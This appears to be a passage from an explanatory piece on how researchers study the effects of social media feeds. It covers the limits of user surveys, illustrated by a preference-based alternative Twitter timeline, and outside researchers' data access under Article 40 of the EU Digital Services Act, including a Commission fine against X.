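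Surveys can reveal that people dislike what they click on, as surveys of Twitter users did, but they are a less reliable guide to what a feed should show instead. Milli and colleagues built an alternative timeline from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's timeline. People may also be unaware of how a feed has changed them, and a survey can't detect those changes without a comparison group.

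Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act lets vetted outside researchers request internal data from the largest platforms to study risks to society. The detailed rules for these requests took effect on 29 October 2025. Even access to public data has been contentious, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers who sought such data.

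The Act gives researchers access to data but doesn't let them decide which users get which feed. Ordinary logs obtained under it would have the same weaknesses as other logs, though researchers could link them to surveys. The most valuable records would probably be the results of randomised tests that platforms have already run, and a platform that obeyed a ban on experiments would have none to share.
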